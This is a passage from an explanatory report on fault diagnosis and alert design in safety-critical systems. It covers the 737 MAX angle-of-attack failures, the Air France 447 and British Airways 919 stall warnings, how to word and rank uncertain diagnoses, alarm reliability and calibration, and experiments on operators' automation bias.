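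On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same 20-degree difference. They noticed the automatic trimming, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. From this quick, reversible test he learned what to turn off, but not that a sensor had failed. The crew continued with manual trim, and the stick shaker ran for the entire flight.

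FAA rules require alerts to help a crew identify the problem and choose an action, even when several alerts appear at once. The crews on these three flights received much the same alerts, but each responded differently. Boeing had tested the stabiliser movement in a simulator, but without the other alerts.

MCAS could have acted safely without identifying the faulty sensor, by comparing the two sensors and not trimming whenever they differed widely. The pilots would have lost a handling aid that they needed only at high angles of attack. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing developed a software update with further protections, but the Ethiopian aircraft crashed before the update reached the fleet.

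### The missing AOA DISAGREE alert

Boeing intended every 737 MAX to show an AOA DISAGREE alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by a large amount. But the software activated the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which the Lion Air aircraft did not have.

The alert would have given the Lion Air crew a link between the shaking column and the speed and altitude disagreements, but they would still have had to work out which sensor was wrong. The alert also would not have shown them that the trim depended on the same sensor.

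Readings from other instruments were enough to identify the faulty sensor. With the wings level and the air steady, the angle of attack is roughly the nose-up angle minus the climb angle. Suppose the nose points 10 degrees up while the aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute and 250 knots. The climb angle is about 4.5 degrees, so the angle of attack is about 5.5 degrees. If the left sensor reads 25 degrees and the right reads 5, the left one is wrong. A 20-knot error in the speed would change the estimate by only 0.4 degrees.

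No pilot will do this calculation while the control column is shaking, but a computer can do it continuously. The readings on the Ethiopian flight were easier to judge, because an airliner doesn't climb away from a runway at 74.5 degrees to the oncoming air. A pilot who saw that raw value could have rejected it immediately. Raw values would have helped less on the Lion Air flight, where a reading 20 degrees too high could look like a real stall.

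The missing alert might have mattered most on the ground. After the earlier Lion Air flight, the captain reported to an engineer the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that sets how heavy the controls feel. None of these warnings refers to the angle-of-attack sensor. An AOA DISAGREE report would have directed the engineer to the sensors while there was time to test them.

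The Ethiopian flight crashed even though its crew knew more about the fault. In November 2018, the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to leave the trim switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed these switches and apparently moved them to cutout, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that electric trim was on again. MCAS pushed the nose down five seconds later. A clearer alert would have helped this crew only if it had come early enough to prevent the first nose-down movement or had led to a procedure that restored the trim.

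### Boeing's enhanced system

In Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), company engineers describe a new angle-of-attack system for the 737-10, the longest MAX. The system still has two vanes, but it can identify the faulty one by comparing each vane's movements with those expected in flight. Five software monitors make these checks, and the article describes three.

The first monitor covers take-off, when a vane should swing briefly to a high value as the nose rises, then fall to near zero once the aircraft gains speed. Another monitor checks for signs of a bird strike, which can turn a vane to a very high value and cut off the electric current that keeps it free of ice.

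If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' main displays show AOA FAIL and identify the left or right vane. On the Lion Air flight, a check that caught the faulty vane would have removed the cause of the false stall warning, the speed and altitude disagreements and the unwanted trim, leaving the crew with one message. The software handles the conflict and the crew still learn about it, which answers both sides of the argument about automatic resolution.

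The weakness of using a monitor to identify the faulty vane is that crews would be very likely to believe a wrong answer. If the monitor rejected the working vane, the aircraft would keep using the faulty one and the message would direct the crew to the wrong side, as the failure message did on the A321. Boeing's test pilots inserted simulated failures during flights, and Bill Quashnock, the deputy chief pilot for the 737, says the monitors gave the correct indications each time.

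Boeing's engineers also searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous generation of 737s. One of them, Jonathan Morrow, says that they found every case of angle-of-attack sensor failure and that the monitors would have caught them all. This is the manufacturer's own retrospective claim, and the article doesn't give the number of failures. The number matters because, if the monitors caught 30 failures out of 30, the true rate of missed failures could still be as high as about 10 per cent, whereas 300 out of 300 would make a rate above 1 per cent unlikely. Both limits assume that the engineers did not design the monitors around the same failures and that they could recognise every failure in the records.

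The claim also leaves out false alarms. If the monitors wrongly rejected a working vane on one flight in 100,000, three million flights would produce 30 false AOA FAIL messages. None of the three monitors that Boeing describes would obviously catch a vane that froze at a normal angle during cruise, as two did on XL Airways Flight 888T, though one of the two monitors it doesn't describe might.

Pilots also get a switch that turns off the stick shaker. Canada's regulator demanded it when the MAX returned to service, because the constant noise and vibration made it harder to fly safely. Boeing's engineers call it a manual backup in case the monitors don't detect a false reading. It would have helped the earlier Lion Air crew, whose control column shook for a whole flight. But a pilot might also silence a genuine warning, as the A320 crew near Perth might have done if they'd had one.

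### The retrofit law

The US Congress has made these changes compulsory for the whole MAX fleet, and FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out how the agency will apply the law. Starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, it may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX unless the aircraft has an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, or their equivalents. Starting three years after certification, nobody may operate a MAX without them. According to FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, Boeing must pay for the changes because it holds the type certificate.

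The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026 (CAPA, *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10*, 2026). The resulting deadlines are October 2027 for newly built aircraft and October 2029 for existing ones, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. The FAA had certified the smaller 737-7 on 3 August, after requiring changes to its flight-control software and crew alerts (FAA, 2026).

Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) says the enhanced system will be standard on all new MAX aircraft and retrofitted to existing ones. Until the retrofits are complete, some pilots may switch between aircraft with and without AOA FAIL from one day to the next, so airlines will have to train them for both.

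### When a warning depends on the suspect data

A false reading can switch a warning off as well as on. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. It stayed in the stall until it hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

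According to the French investigators' early account, reposted by ATC Network as *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, the speeds on the captain's display and the standby instrument disagreed for a little less than a minute. At about 2:11:40, all the recorded speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and they needed a valid angle to produce a stall warning.

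That rule makes sense on a runway, because a vane needs a strong airflow to line up properly. In a deep stall, however, lowering the nose could raise the measured speed above 60 knots, which would make the angle reading valid again and restart the warning. Pulling the nose back up could then stop the warning. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would wrongly conclude that lowering the nose made things worse.

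The crew had other reasons to doubt the stall warnings. They knew they had lost reliable airspeed, and according to the Flight Safety Foundation, they either thought the warnings were spurious or mistook the shaking of the airframe for a sign of flying too fast. According to the NTSB, French investigators concluded that the failure messages, which appeared one after another, did not allow the crew to diagnose the blocked probes quickly or connect them with the right procedure.

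AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* points out that the aircraft also had no direct display of angle of attack. A rough value could have been calculated from other measurements, without using the angle-of-attack sensors. The last recorded data show the nose 16.2 degrees up and the aircraft falling at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots straight down. Even at a forward speed of 200 knots, the flight path would have sloped down by 28 degrees. Adding the nose-up angle gives an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees, far beyond the angle at which an airliner's wing stalls.

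The investigators called for a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds, according to Flying. A modest improvement would be to display "no stall" and "no valid data" differently, since silence could mean either on Flight 447. A message such as STALL WARNING UNAVAILABLE would at least have warned the pilots not to take silence as a sign that the plane wasn't stalled.

Flight 447 also shows the limits of withdrawing a value and offering a fallback. When airspeed readings become unreliable, pilots can fly at a known nose angle and thrust setting, which together give a predictable speed. The crew recognised that they had lost the airspeed readings but did not carry out the checklist. Operators need to know a fallback well enough to use it when startled, and removing a value from the display does not ensure that they do.

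### British Airways Flight 919

On 6 July 2026, a British Airways A320 from Düsseldorf received two stall warnings while approaching Heathrow. BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways* gives the preliminary account from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). An air data reference unit failed, triggering the first warning. The flight controls had reverted to a mode with less automatic stall protection, and the crew declared an urgency. A second warning sounded at 3,000 feet, with a "possible aggressive recovery". The crew then declared a full emergency and landed safely.

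The latest reports found are from the end of July and do not establish whether either warning was valid. De Vries (2026) notes in *An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings* that the AAIB had not determined a cause or said that the aircraft stalled. Some newspapers reported a stall and a mistake by the first officer, but the AAIB had confirmed neither, according to IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings*. A search for AAIB findings from September onwards found nothing newer.

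The crew's difficulty, de Vries explains, is that the computers calculate the stall warning from the same data that are under suspicion. A warning from a faulty sensor sounds the same as one from a working sensor. Suppose a crew think there is a 1 in 10 chance that their aircraft is close to a stall. If a faulty sensor is equally likely to trigger the warning whether or not the aircraft is close to a stall, hearing it leaves the chance at 1 in 10. If the warning comes from a separate, working sensor that triggers it in 95 per cent of real cases and 1 per cent of others, the chance rises to about 91 per cent.

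A 1 in 10 chance that a stall is real may still justify a recovery, because ignoring a real stall near the ground is likely to be fatal. But an unnecessary recovery is also risky. Flight 919 reportedly lost 800 feet, descending to about 2,200 feet on the approach to a large city's airport. The crew of a British Airways 747 had faced a similar problem in June 2019, with far more height to spare, when unreliable airspeed set off overspeed and stall warnings at the top of the climb. They followed both the stall procedure and the one for unreliable airspeed, and the AAIB concluded that the stall procedure had not been required.

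Operators can decide more easily when they have time to prepare. In April 2012 the crew of a British Airways A321 noticed abnormal angle-of-attack readings and foresaw that these might cause false stall warnings. According to AeroInside's *British Airways A321 at London on Apr 20th 2012, unreliable airspeeds*, they discussed the failures and what might follow, then diverted to Stansted and landed safely. They were able to plan because they could tell which readings were suspect before any warning sounded.

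A designer could give other crews some of this advantage by displaying the source of each warning. A pilot who saw STALL, LEFT SENSOR ONLY would have reason to check the right-hand instruments, but would find STALL, BOTH SENSORS much harder to dismiss. The second message could still be false if both sensors had frozen, so the computers would also need to compare the reported angle with one calculated from the aircraft's attitude and flight path.

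## How should an uncertain diagnosis be worded and ranked?

Suppose the tank has its second level sensor, L2, and both level readings fall by 2 litres a minute while the flow meters agree. This leaves the ambiguity group described earlier: a leak, F1 reading high, or F2 reading low. The readings fit all three equally well, but in the plant's maintenance records, F1 has drifted six times and F2 three times for every leak.

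Evidence that fits every candidate equally well doesn't change their relative chances, so the software can convert these rates directly into probabilities. These are 60 per cent for F1, 30 per cent for F2 and 10 per cent for a leak. The designer still has to decide what to show on the screen.

### Five formats for one diagnosis

| Format | What the screen shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
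| One named cause | F1 READS HIGH | This will be wrong four times in ten, and sometimes the tank will be leaking |
| Ranked list | F1 HIGH, F2 LOW, LEAK | The gaps between the ranks: 60, 30 and 10 per cent give the same list as 98, 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Cause with a probability | F1 READS HIGH, 60% | What makes up the other 40 per cent |
| Causes not yet excluded | LEAK, F1 HIGH OR F2 LOW | An F1 fault is six times as likely as a leak |
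| Cause unknown | CAUSE UNKNOWN | The level sensors agree and only three causes remain |

A diagnosis that names a single cause is the quickest to read, and it does no harm if every possible cause calls for the same action. Here, a technician would go to recalibrate F1 while the tank might be leaking. Adding "60%" shows the operator that the diagnosis may be wrong, but not that one of the alternatives is dangerous.

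The list of causes not yet excluded still shows the operator that a leak is possible. It works well with three causes but not with twelve, because an operator can't act on twelve possibilities at once. "Cause unknown" is the right message for the hose left running into the tank, where the readings match none of the software's known faults. Using the same words for the ambiguity group would leave out the information gained from the second level sensor. A designer could distinguish the two cases with "NO KNOWN FAULT FITS" and "THREE CAUSES POSSIBLE".

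Words such as "possible" and "probable" are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities, because one operator may take "possible leak" to mean a 1% chance and another a 40% chance. A count such as "1 in 10 past cases like this was a leak" can be clearer than a word or a percentage, because it also shows the operator that the probability came from past cases, which may not resemble the present one.

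Operators' preferences may not be enough to choose a display format. Palmer (1989), in *Display Interface Concepts for Automated Fault Diagnosis*, showed twelve people, seven of them pilots, the status of an aircraft engine for one second at a time and then questioned them about it. They scored 88 per cent with block diagrams and 80 per cent with pictures of the engine's parts, a difference that was not statistically significant, yet all twelve preferred the pictures. Palmer still favoured pictures overall for showing engine status and how a fault had spread. The study did not address the harder problems of how to present alternative explanations and how to rank them by likelihood.

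### Why the likeliest cause may not decide the action

Suppose ignoring a leak causes a loss of 100 units, shutting the tank down a loss of 5, and sending someone to look underneath it a loss of 1. Assume for now that looking always reveals a leak if there is one, and that running for a while with a faulty flow meter causes no loss.

| Choice | Cost if a meter is wrong (90%) | Cost if the tank leaks (10%) | Average cost |
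|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Shut down | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Check, and shut down only for a leak | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

An operator who acts on the most likely cause will continue and recalibrate F1, which costs the most on average. Checking first costs far less than the other choices. The earlier inequality for Enbridge's pipeline compared only stopping and continuing, but an inexpensive check is a third choice that is often better than both.

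The best choice doesn't depend much on the exact probability of a leak. If that probability is *p*, continuing costs 100*p* on average, shutting down costs 5, and checking costs 1 + 5*p*. Checking is therefore best whenever *p* is between about 1 and 80 per cent. The operator needs to know that the probability is within this range, but an estimate of 10 per cent calls for the same action as one of 20 per cent.

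The check doesn't have to be perfect either. If a person looking under the tank misses a fraction *m* of leaks, the average loss from checking rises to 1.5 + 9.5*m*. This stays below the 5 units for shutting down as long as the check finds at least 63 per cent of leaks. A slow check is also better than an immediate shutdown if waiting for the result adds less than 35 units of damage when there really is a leak. The crew of TransAsia 235 had no comparable margin, because they could lose the aircraft by waiting.

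These sums suggest that the display should name the dangerous alternative and the check that would exclude it:

PROBABLE FLOW METER FAULT (9 IN 10)
LEAK NOT EXCLUDED (1 IN 10)
LOOK UNDER TANK BEFORE CONTINUING

The first line combines F1 and F2 because the operator's next step is the same for both. The operator can decide more easily between two groups based on the action required than among three components. The technician who recalibrates the meters will need F1 and F2 listed separately.

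A designer could instead rank the causes by probability multiplied by the harm from ignoring them. This would put the leak first and draw attention to the danger, but an operator could easily read the top entry as the most likely cause and shut down. Because the potential harm hardly changes from day to day, the leak would also top almost every list, and operators would learn to skip it. Keeping "most likely" and "not excluded" on separate lines prevents the misreading but only reduces the skipping, so the software should also remove the leak line once someone has checked for a leak.

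### Why rare faults produce false alarms

An alarm is also a diagnosis, with only two possible answers, and its reliability depends heavily on how common the fault is. Suppose software inspects 10,000 pumps, of which 1 per cent are faulty. It detects 95 per cent of the faulty pumps and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the sound ones. It therefore raises 95 alarms for the 100 faulty pumps and 495 for the 9,900 sound ones, so only about 16 per cent of the 590 alarms are true.

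Better detection would barely increase the proportion of true alarms, which would reach only 17 per cent even if the software caught every faulty pump. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent. If the fault were ten times as rare, with the original detection and false-alarm rates, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be true.

A second test of the same quality can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. It then confirms about 90 of the 95 true alarms and only about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 78 per cent of the pumps that fail both tests are faulty.

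The same arithmetic applies to real alarm systems. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that well over half of the alarms may be false in some air traffic systems. People who meet many false alarms often respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Yet an alarm that is true 16 per cent of the time can still be useful, and with the tank's costs it is well inside the range in which the operator should check. Problems arise when the display presents the alarm as a certainty, or when checks are so slow or frequent that operators stop making them.

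### Alarms with more than two levels

A likelihood alarm uses several levels to show how probable the reported condition is. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people perform a tracking task while judging whether four numbers they were shown came from a "signal" or "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitor alerted them to the likelihood of a signal. The experiment suggested that likelihood displays could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to the load on their attention.

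That evidence is thin. According to Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Sorkin's experiment had only four participants, and likelihood alarms did better than ordinary ones only when the workload was high. They also say that Sorkin reported no advantage for likelihood alarms over ordinary ones in dividing attention, which is hard to reconcile with the original claim.

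Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger experiment with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated how much of each chemical to order while also deciding whether to repair containers of the finished product. An automatic system inspected a new container every eight seconds. For half of the participants, it showed either green or a red alarm, "molecular weight is too high". The other half also had an amber warning, "molecular weight is possibly too high". Both versions produced 68 alerts for every 100 containers, but the version with the amber warning divided them into 52 warnings and 16 alarms, and 14 of the 16 alarms were true.

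Half of each group could also open a picture showing whether the container was really faulty. Among those who could not, users of the two-level system repaired the container after about two thirds of alarms. Users of the three-level system repaired it after 99 per cent of alarms and 31 per cent of warnings, made significantly fewer wrong decisions, and completed more orders correctly.

When people could check the container, the two groups made equally few wrong decisions. Users of the three-level system still had more time for the ordering task, because they often acted on red alarms without checking. They also rated their system as more trustworthy, although their trust fell slightly during the experiment while the two-level users' trust rose.

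The total number of wrong decisions counts an ignored fault and a needless repair as equally bad. Suppose 29 of the 68 alerts were true, which fits the roughly 30 per cent of containers that were faulty, and that people without the picture couldn't tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour. The two-level users would then have ignored about 10 real faults and made about 26 needless repairs. The three-level users would also have ignored about 10, nearly all of them flagged by amber warnings, but made about 13 needless repairs.

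On these assumptions, the amber level saved operators work but did not help them catch more faults. Wiczorek and Manzey say it reduced both kinds of error, but acknowledge that it moved the cry-wolf effect from the alarms to the warnings. In a plant where a missed fault costs twenty times as much as a needless repair, halving the needless repairs would be a modest gain.

A follow-up experiment at the same Berlin university produced an awkward result for likelihood alarms. The 60 students each used one of four systems and could not check the alerts.

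| System | Share of each alert type that was true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, low threshold | 43% | Worst at separating faulty containers from sound ones |
| Three levels | 88% and 29% | No significant improvement on the first system |
| Four levels | 88%, 50% and 18% | Significantly better than the first system |
| Two levels, high threshold | 69% | Best of the four, with the fewest missed faults |

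The high-threshold system missed more faults than the others because it stayed green for borderline cases. But its users acted on almost every alarm, which more than made up for the missed faults. Most users of the four-level system ignored the lowest warnings, and half of them treated the next level as an alarm, so they used the system almost as if it had two levels.

Designers should be cautious about copying the high threshold for a rare and dangerous fault, because about 30 per cent of the containers in the experiment were faulty and participants lost the same two points for either kind of error. The experiment does give good reason to doubt that adding levels will always help. Each level should correspond to a different action, such as "check" or "shut down", because operators will probably merge levels that call for the same action.

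Evidence from a simulated flying task is less favourable still. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a tracking task and an alert for nearby traffic, and varied the alert's threshold, its number of levels and whether the pilots saw or heard it. Colcombe reports in a dissertation that likelihood alerts did not offset the disadvantage of a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey object that the alert levels in the traffic experiments reflected the distance between aircraft, so they showed how urgent a conflict was more than how likely it was. The distinction is reasonable, because a faint sign of a leak and a confirmed slow leak may both warrant an amber light, but the operator should investigate the first and schedule a repair for the second.

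### Confidence that changes during operation

A diagnosis aid, software that proposes the cause of an abnormal condition, can be right 80 per cent of the time overall but much less likely to be right in a particular case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, examined whether pilots do better when they can see this difference. Their aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Icing can be ambiguous, because a stall caused by ice on the wing and one caused by ice on the tailplane require roughly opposite movements of the control column.

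Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw a continually updated display of its current confidence and how that confidence had changed. This second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, which the Kegworth crew never did.

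This is good evidence for showing changing confidence instead of a fixed reliability figure. Both groups had the aid, so the experiment doesn't show whether pilots do better with it than without it. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports another icing experiment that compared pilots with and without an aid. Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed the icing condition, and one had a command display that showed what to do about it.

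Both the status display and the command display helped pilots when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display or the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and colleagues recommend status displays for high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. The study had only nine pilots per group, but it makes sense that wrong commands did more harm. A pilot can follow a command without checking it, but a pilot shown a diagnosis still has to choose an action and can compare the diagnosis with the aircraft's behaviour first.

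The tank message above also contains a command, LOOK UNDER TANK. If the diagnosis is wrong, following that command costs 1 unit and leaves the plant running. A command to shut down or to add water would need a much more certain diagnosis.

### What a stated 70 per cent must mean

A displayed probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the diagnosis turns out to be right. Diagnoses given a probability of 70 per cent, for example, should be right about 70 per cent of the time. A single wrong diagnosis can't prove the figure wrong, because about three in ten of these diagnoses should be wrong.

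To test calibration, engineers collect past diagnoses and find the true cause of each by inspection. They group the diagnoses by stated probability, for example 60 to 70 per cent, and compare each group's average stated probability with the share that proved correct. If only 50 of 100 diagnoses stated at 70 per cent were correct, the software is overconfident, and the engineers can adjust it to show 50 per cent in such cases.

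Testing whether diagnoses given as 70 per cent likely are right 70 per cent of the time takes more cases than many plants have. With 100 such diagnoses, well-calibrated software would usually be right between 61 and 79 times. With 20, it would usually be right between 10 and 18 times, so the test could not distinguish a true 70 per cent from 50 or 90. Engineers would need about 320 cases to estimate the figure to within 5 percentage points, and few plants have that many leaks.

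Maintenance records can also make the software look better than it is. Suppose the screen shows F1 READS HIGH, 90%, and a technician adjusts F1 until the residual disappears. The record will probably list the diagnosis as correct, but adjusting an accurate meter can also remove a residual caused by a real leak. Engineers should count a diagnosis as confirmed only if someone tested the meter against an independent standard. They should also inspect F1 in some cases where the software did not suspect it, to learn how often the software misses a fault there.

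Good calibration doesn't distinguish between the faults in an ambiguity group. The tank's fault probabilities of 10, 60 and 30 per cent are perfectly calibrated if the maintenance rates are right, but they don't identify which fault is present. An operator also needs to know whether a probability comes from current readings or only from past rates, because only a new measurement can improve one based on past rates alone.

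### Outside the training conditions

A confidence figure can be accurate on average but wrong in the conditions that matter most. Suppose a diagnosis marked 70 per cent is correct in 90 per cent of cases during steady running but only 50 per cent during start-up. If the test includes equal numbers of both, the software will pass. Operators will then trust the diagnosis too much during start-up, when the readings are changing quickly. Engineers can detect this problem by testing each operating condition separately, although that leaves even fewer cases for each test.

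Fault rates can also change. Suppose the plant starts running a corrosive liquid through the tank, and leaks become ten times as common. The relative rates are now 10 for a leak, 6 for F1 and 3 for F2, so the true probability of a leak is 53 per cent, but the screen still shows 10 per cent and its ranking is wrong too. Checking first is still the cheapest choice, because 53 per cent is between 1 and 80 per cent. A display that names the check will therefore guide the operator correctly even with badly outdated probabilities, whereas one that shows only F1 READS HIGH, 60% will not.

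A classifier may still report high confidence in completely unfamiliar conditions, so the display should then replace the percentage with an explanation such as OUTSIDE TESTED RANGE. Warning operators about such conditions in advance also helps. Atoyan and colleagues cite research in which people performed better when they knew which conditions were likely to make an automated aid fail. Without this knowledge, people tend to expect near-perfect automation, and their trust can collapse after an unexplained error.

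*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes a tool that combines several of these ideas. It is for operators who supervise the refuelling of hydrogen-powered ships from a control room. If hydrogen leaks, one set of models estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings. Another model forecasts how the gas will spread and gives the operator a map of concentrations with confidence bounds. The aim is to let operators act before the gas reaches about 4 per cent in air, the concentration at which it can burn and an independent system shuts everything down.

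Confidence bounds are useful here only if operators relate them to the flammable limit of 4 per cent. Suppose the forecast is 3 per cent hydrogen, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The most likely outcome is safe, but there is an 11 per cent chance that the concentration will exceed the limit. A line such as "1 IN 9 CHANCE OF REACHING FLAMMABLE LEVEL" would show the operator that risk directly, as "LEAK NOT EXCLUDED" does for the tank.

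Flehmig and colleagues report well-calibrated forecasts, but their data came from hydrogen releases in an open-ended rectangular channel because they knew of no public data from a ship's tank connection space. The result is encouraging, but engineers would have to test the calibration again on a ship. The researchers say it is arguably impossible to guarantee that such models will work well in unfamiliar conditions. Their design therefore checks incoming data for errors, monitors for unfamiliar inputs and lets the operator override the models. The emergency shutdown doesn't depend on the models.

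This is a design proposal with a test of its forecasts, and it suggests only that the tool may help operators. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) reviews 100 studies related to autonomous ships and also proposes a framework, in which software estimates the state of the person supervising a ship from shore and uses this to decide what to explain and when. This could spare a busy operator some reading, but it could also remove the line about the dangerous alternative diagnosis just when an ambiguous fault has made the operator busy. A designer would therefore have to exempt such lines from automatic simplification.

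Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people must keep adjusting how much they rely on an AI system as its performance changes or other sources contradict it. McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 simulator experiment is still the most direct evidence found that a display can help operators do this. The neural network in that experiment was far simpler than current AI models, but the pilots faced the same problem of deciding, case by case, whether to believe it.

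## Do operators check an automated diagnosis?

A message such as LOOK UNDER TANK BEFORE CONTINUING helps only if the operator looks. In laboratory experiments, people made most of the checks they needed, but many still accepted a wrong diagnosis, some after looking at readings that contradicted it.

Suppose the tank has a moisture detector underneath, and the diagnosis aid shows F1 READS HIGH when the tank is actually leaking. A hurried operator recalibrates F1 without opening the detector's reading. A more careful operator opens it, looks at the word WET and recalibrates F1 anyway. Both have followed a wrong diagnosis, which researchers call a commission error. An omission error occurs when the aid shows nothing and an operator who relies on it fails to notice the falling level.

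Automation bias means following an automated suggestion without seeking or weighing evidence against it. Some researchers also use the term for omission errors, where operators miss a fault because the aid didn't report it, but the two need different remedies. Requiring operators to check every diagnosis would help a hurried operator, but it doesn't help when the aid gives no diagnosis.

### A simulated life-support system

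Much of the evidence comes from AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of the air supply in a space capsule. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised the simulated system. It normally keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range automatically. Occasionally a valve blocks, leaks or sticks open, or a sensor fails, and an alarm comes on.

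Participants then had to find the cause and order the matching repair, which took 60 seconds, while controlling the affected gas by hand. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so checking a diagnosis took attention from other work.

Fourteen participants worked without help and 42 had a diagnosis aid. A third of them saw only the name of the fault, and another third also saw a list of actions to take. For the rest, the aid carried out the actions itself once they confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters warned all 42 that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the nineteenth wrong.

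The simulation hid its readings until a participant clicked on a tank, flow meter or graph, then showed that item's reading for ten seconds. The computer logged every click. The researchers had worked out in advance which checks would confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults needed two readings, and harder ones needed three or four. In the hardest cases, two faults fitted the same readings, so participants also had to intervene in the system twice to tell them apart, much as the tank's operator does by closing the valves.

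The main measure was the share of these necessary checks that a participant made before ordering a repair. This is better than counting clicks, since someone can open ten readings and still miss a necessary one.

While the aid was working correctly, participants made 93.5 per cent of the necessary checks. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was sensible. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 participants using it accepted the diagnosis. Of the 14 participants without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

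Of the 14 participants in each group, 6 followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid only named the fault, 7 when it also listed the actions to take, and 5 when it carried them out. These differences were not significant, but the groups could have been too small to detect a moderate difference. In the icing experiment described earlier, pilots did worse with wrong commands than with wrong status information.

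The AutoCAMS aid still prevented more mistakes than it caused. Participants without it ordered the wrong repair first for about 9 per cent of the 19 faults, or roughly 1.7 mistakes each. Participants with it got nearly all of the first 18 right, but 43 per cent got the nineteenth wrong, an average of about 0.4 mistakes each. If people always accepted 43 per cent of wrong diagnoses, an aid would have to be wrong more than one time in five before they did better without it. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, though, and an aid that is wrong mainly about rare, dangerous faults could do more harm than good at a much lower error rate.

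### Looking at a reading without taking it in

Of the 18 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Participants who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, but those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the diagnosis was right. This suggests that they never noticed the readings conflicted with the diagnosis, though they might have noticed and quickly dismissed the conflict.

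Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters asked which readings the participant had opened and how they compared. Eleven participants had accepted the diagnosis, six of them without making all the necessary checks. The other five had made the checks, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when it was much lower.

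Only one of the 11 knew about all the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall the necessary readings.

Four people are not many, and they might have read the flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit the choice they had just made. Questioning them immediately makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Both experiments still suggest that a record of an operator opening the right screen doesn't prove that the operator checked the diagnosis.

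### Faults that the aid does not report

An operator can also rely on an aid to notice that something is wrong. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this in an earlier version of the simulation, with results from 23 students. During training, about half of them saw the aid miss two of ten faults, while the others were only told that it might fail. In the 100-minute main session, the aid correctly handled 11 faults, missed two and finally gave one wrong diagnosis.

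When the aid first missed a fault, 80 per cent of those who had only heard a warning failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. By the second missed fault, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, presumably because those who had only heard a warning had learned from the first to keep watching.

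This experience did not help with the wrong diagnosis. About 74 per cent of the students followed it, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. Those who had followed it had opened only 49 per cent of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 89 per cent for those who caught it. (These figures include readings that were useful but not essential, so they are not comparable with the 93.5 per cent in the later experiment.)

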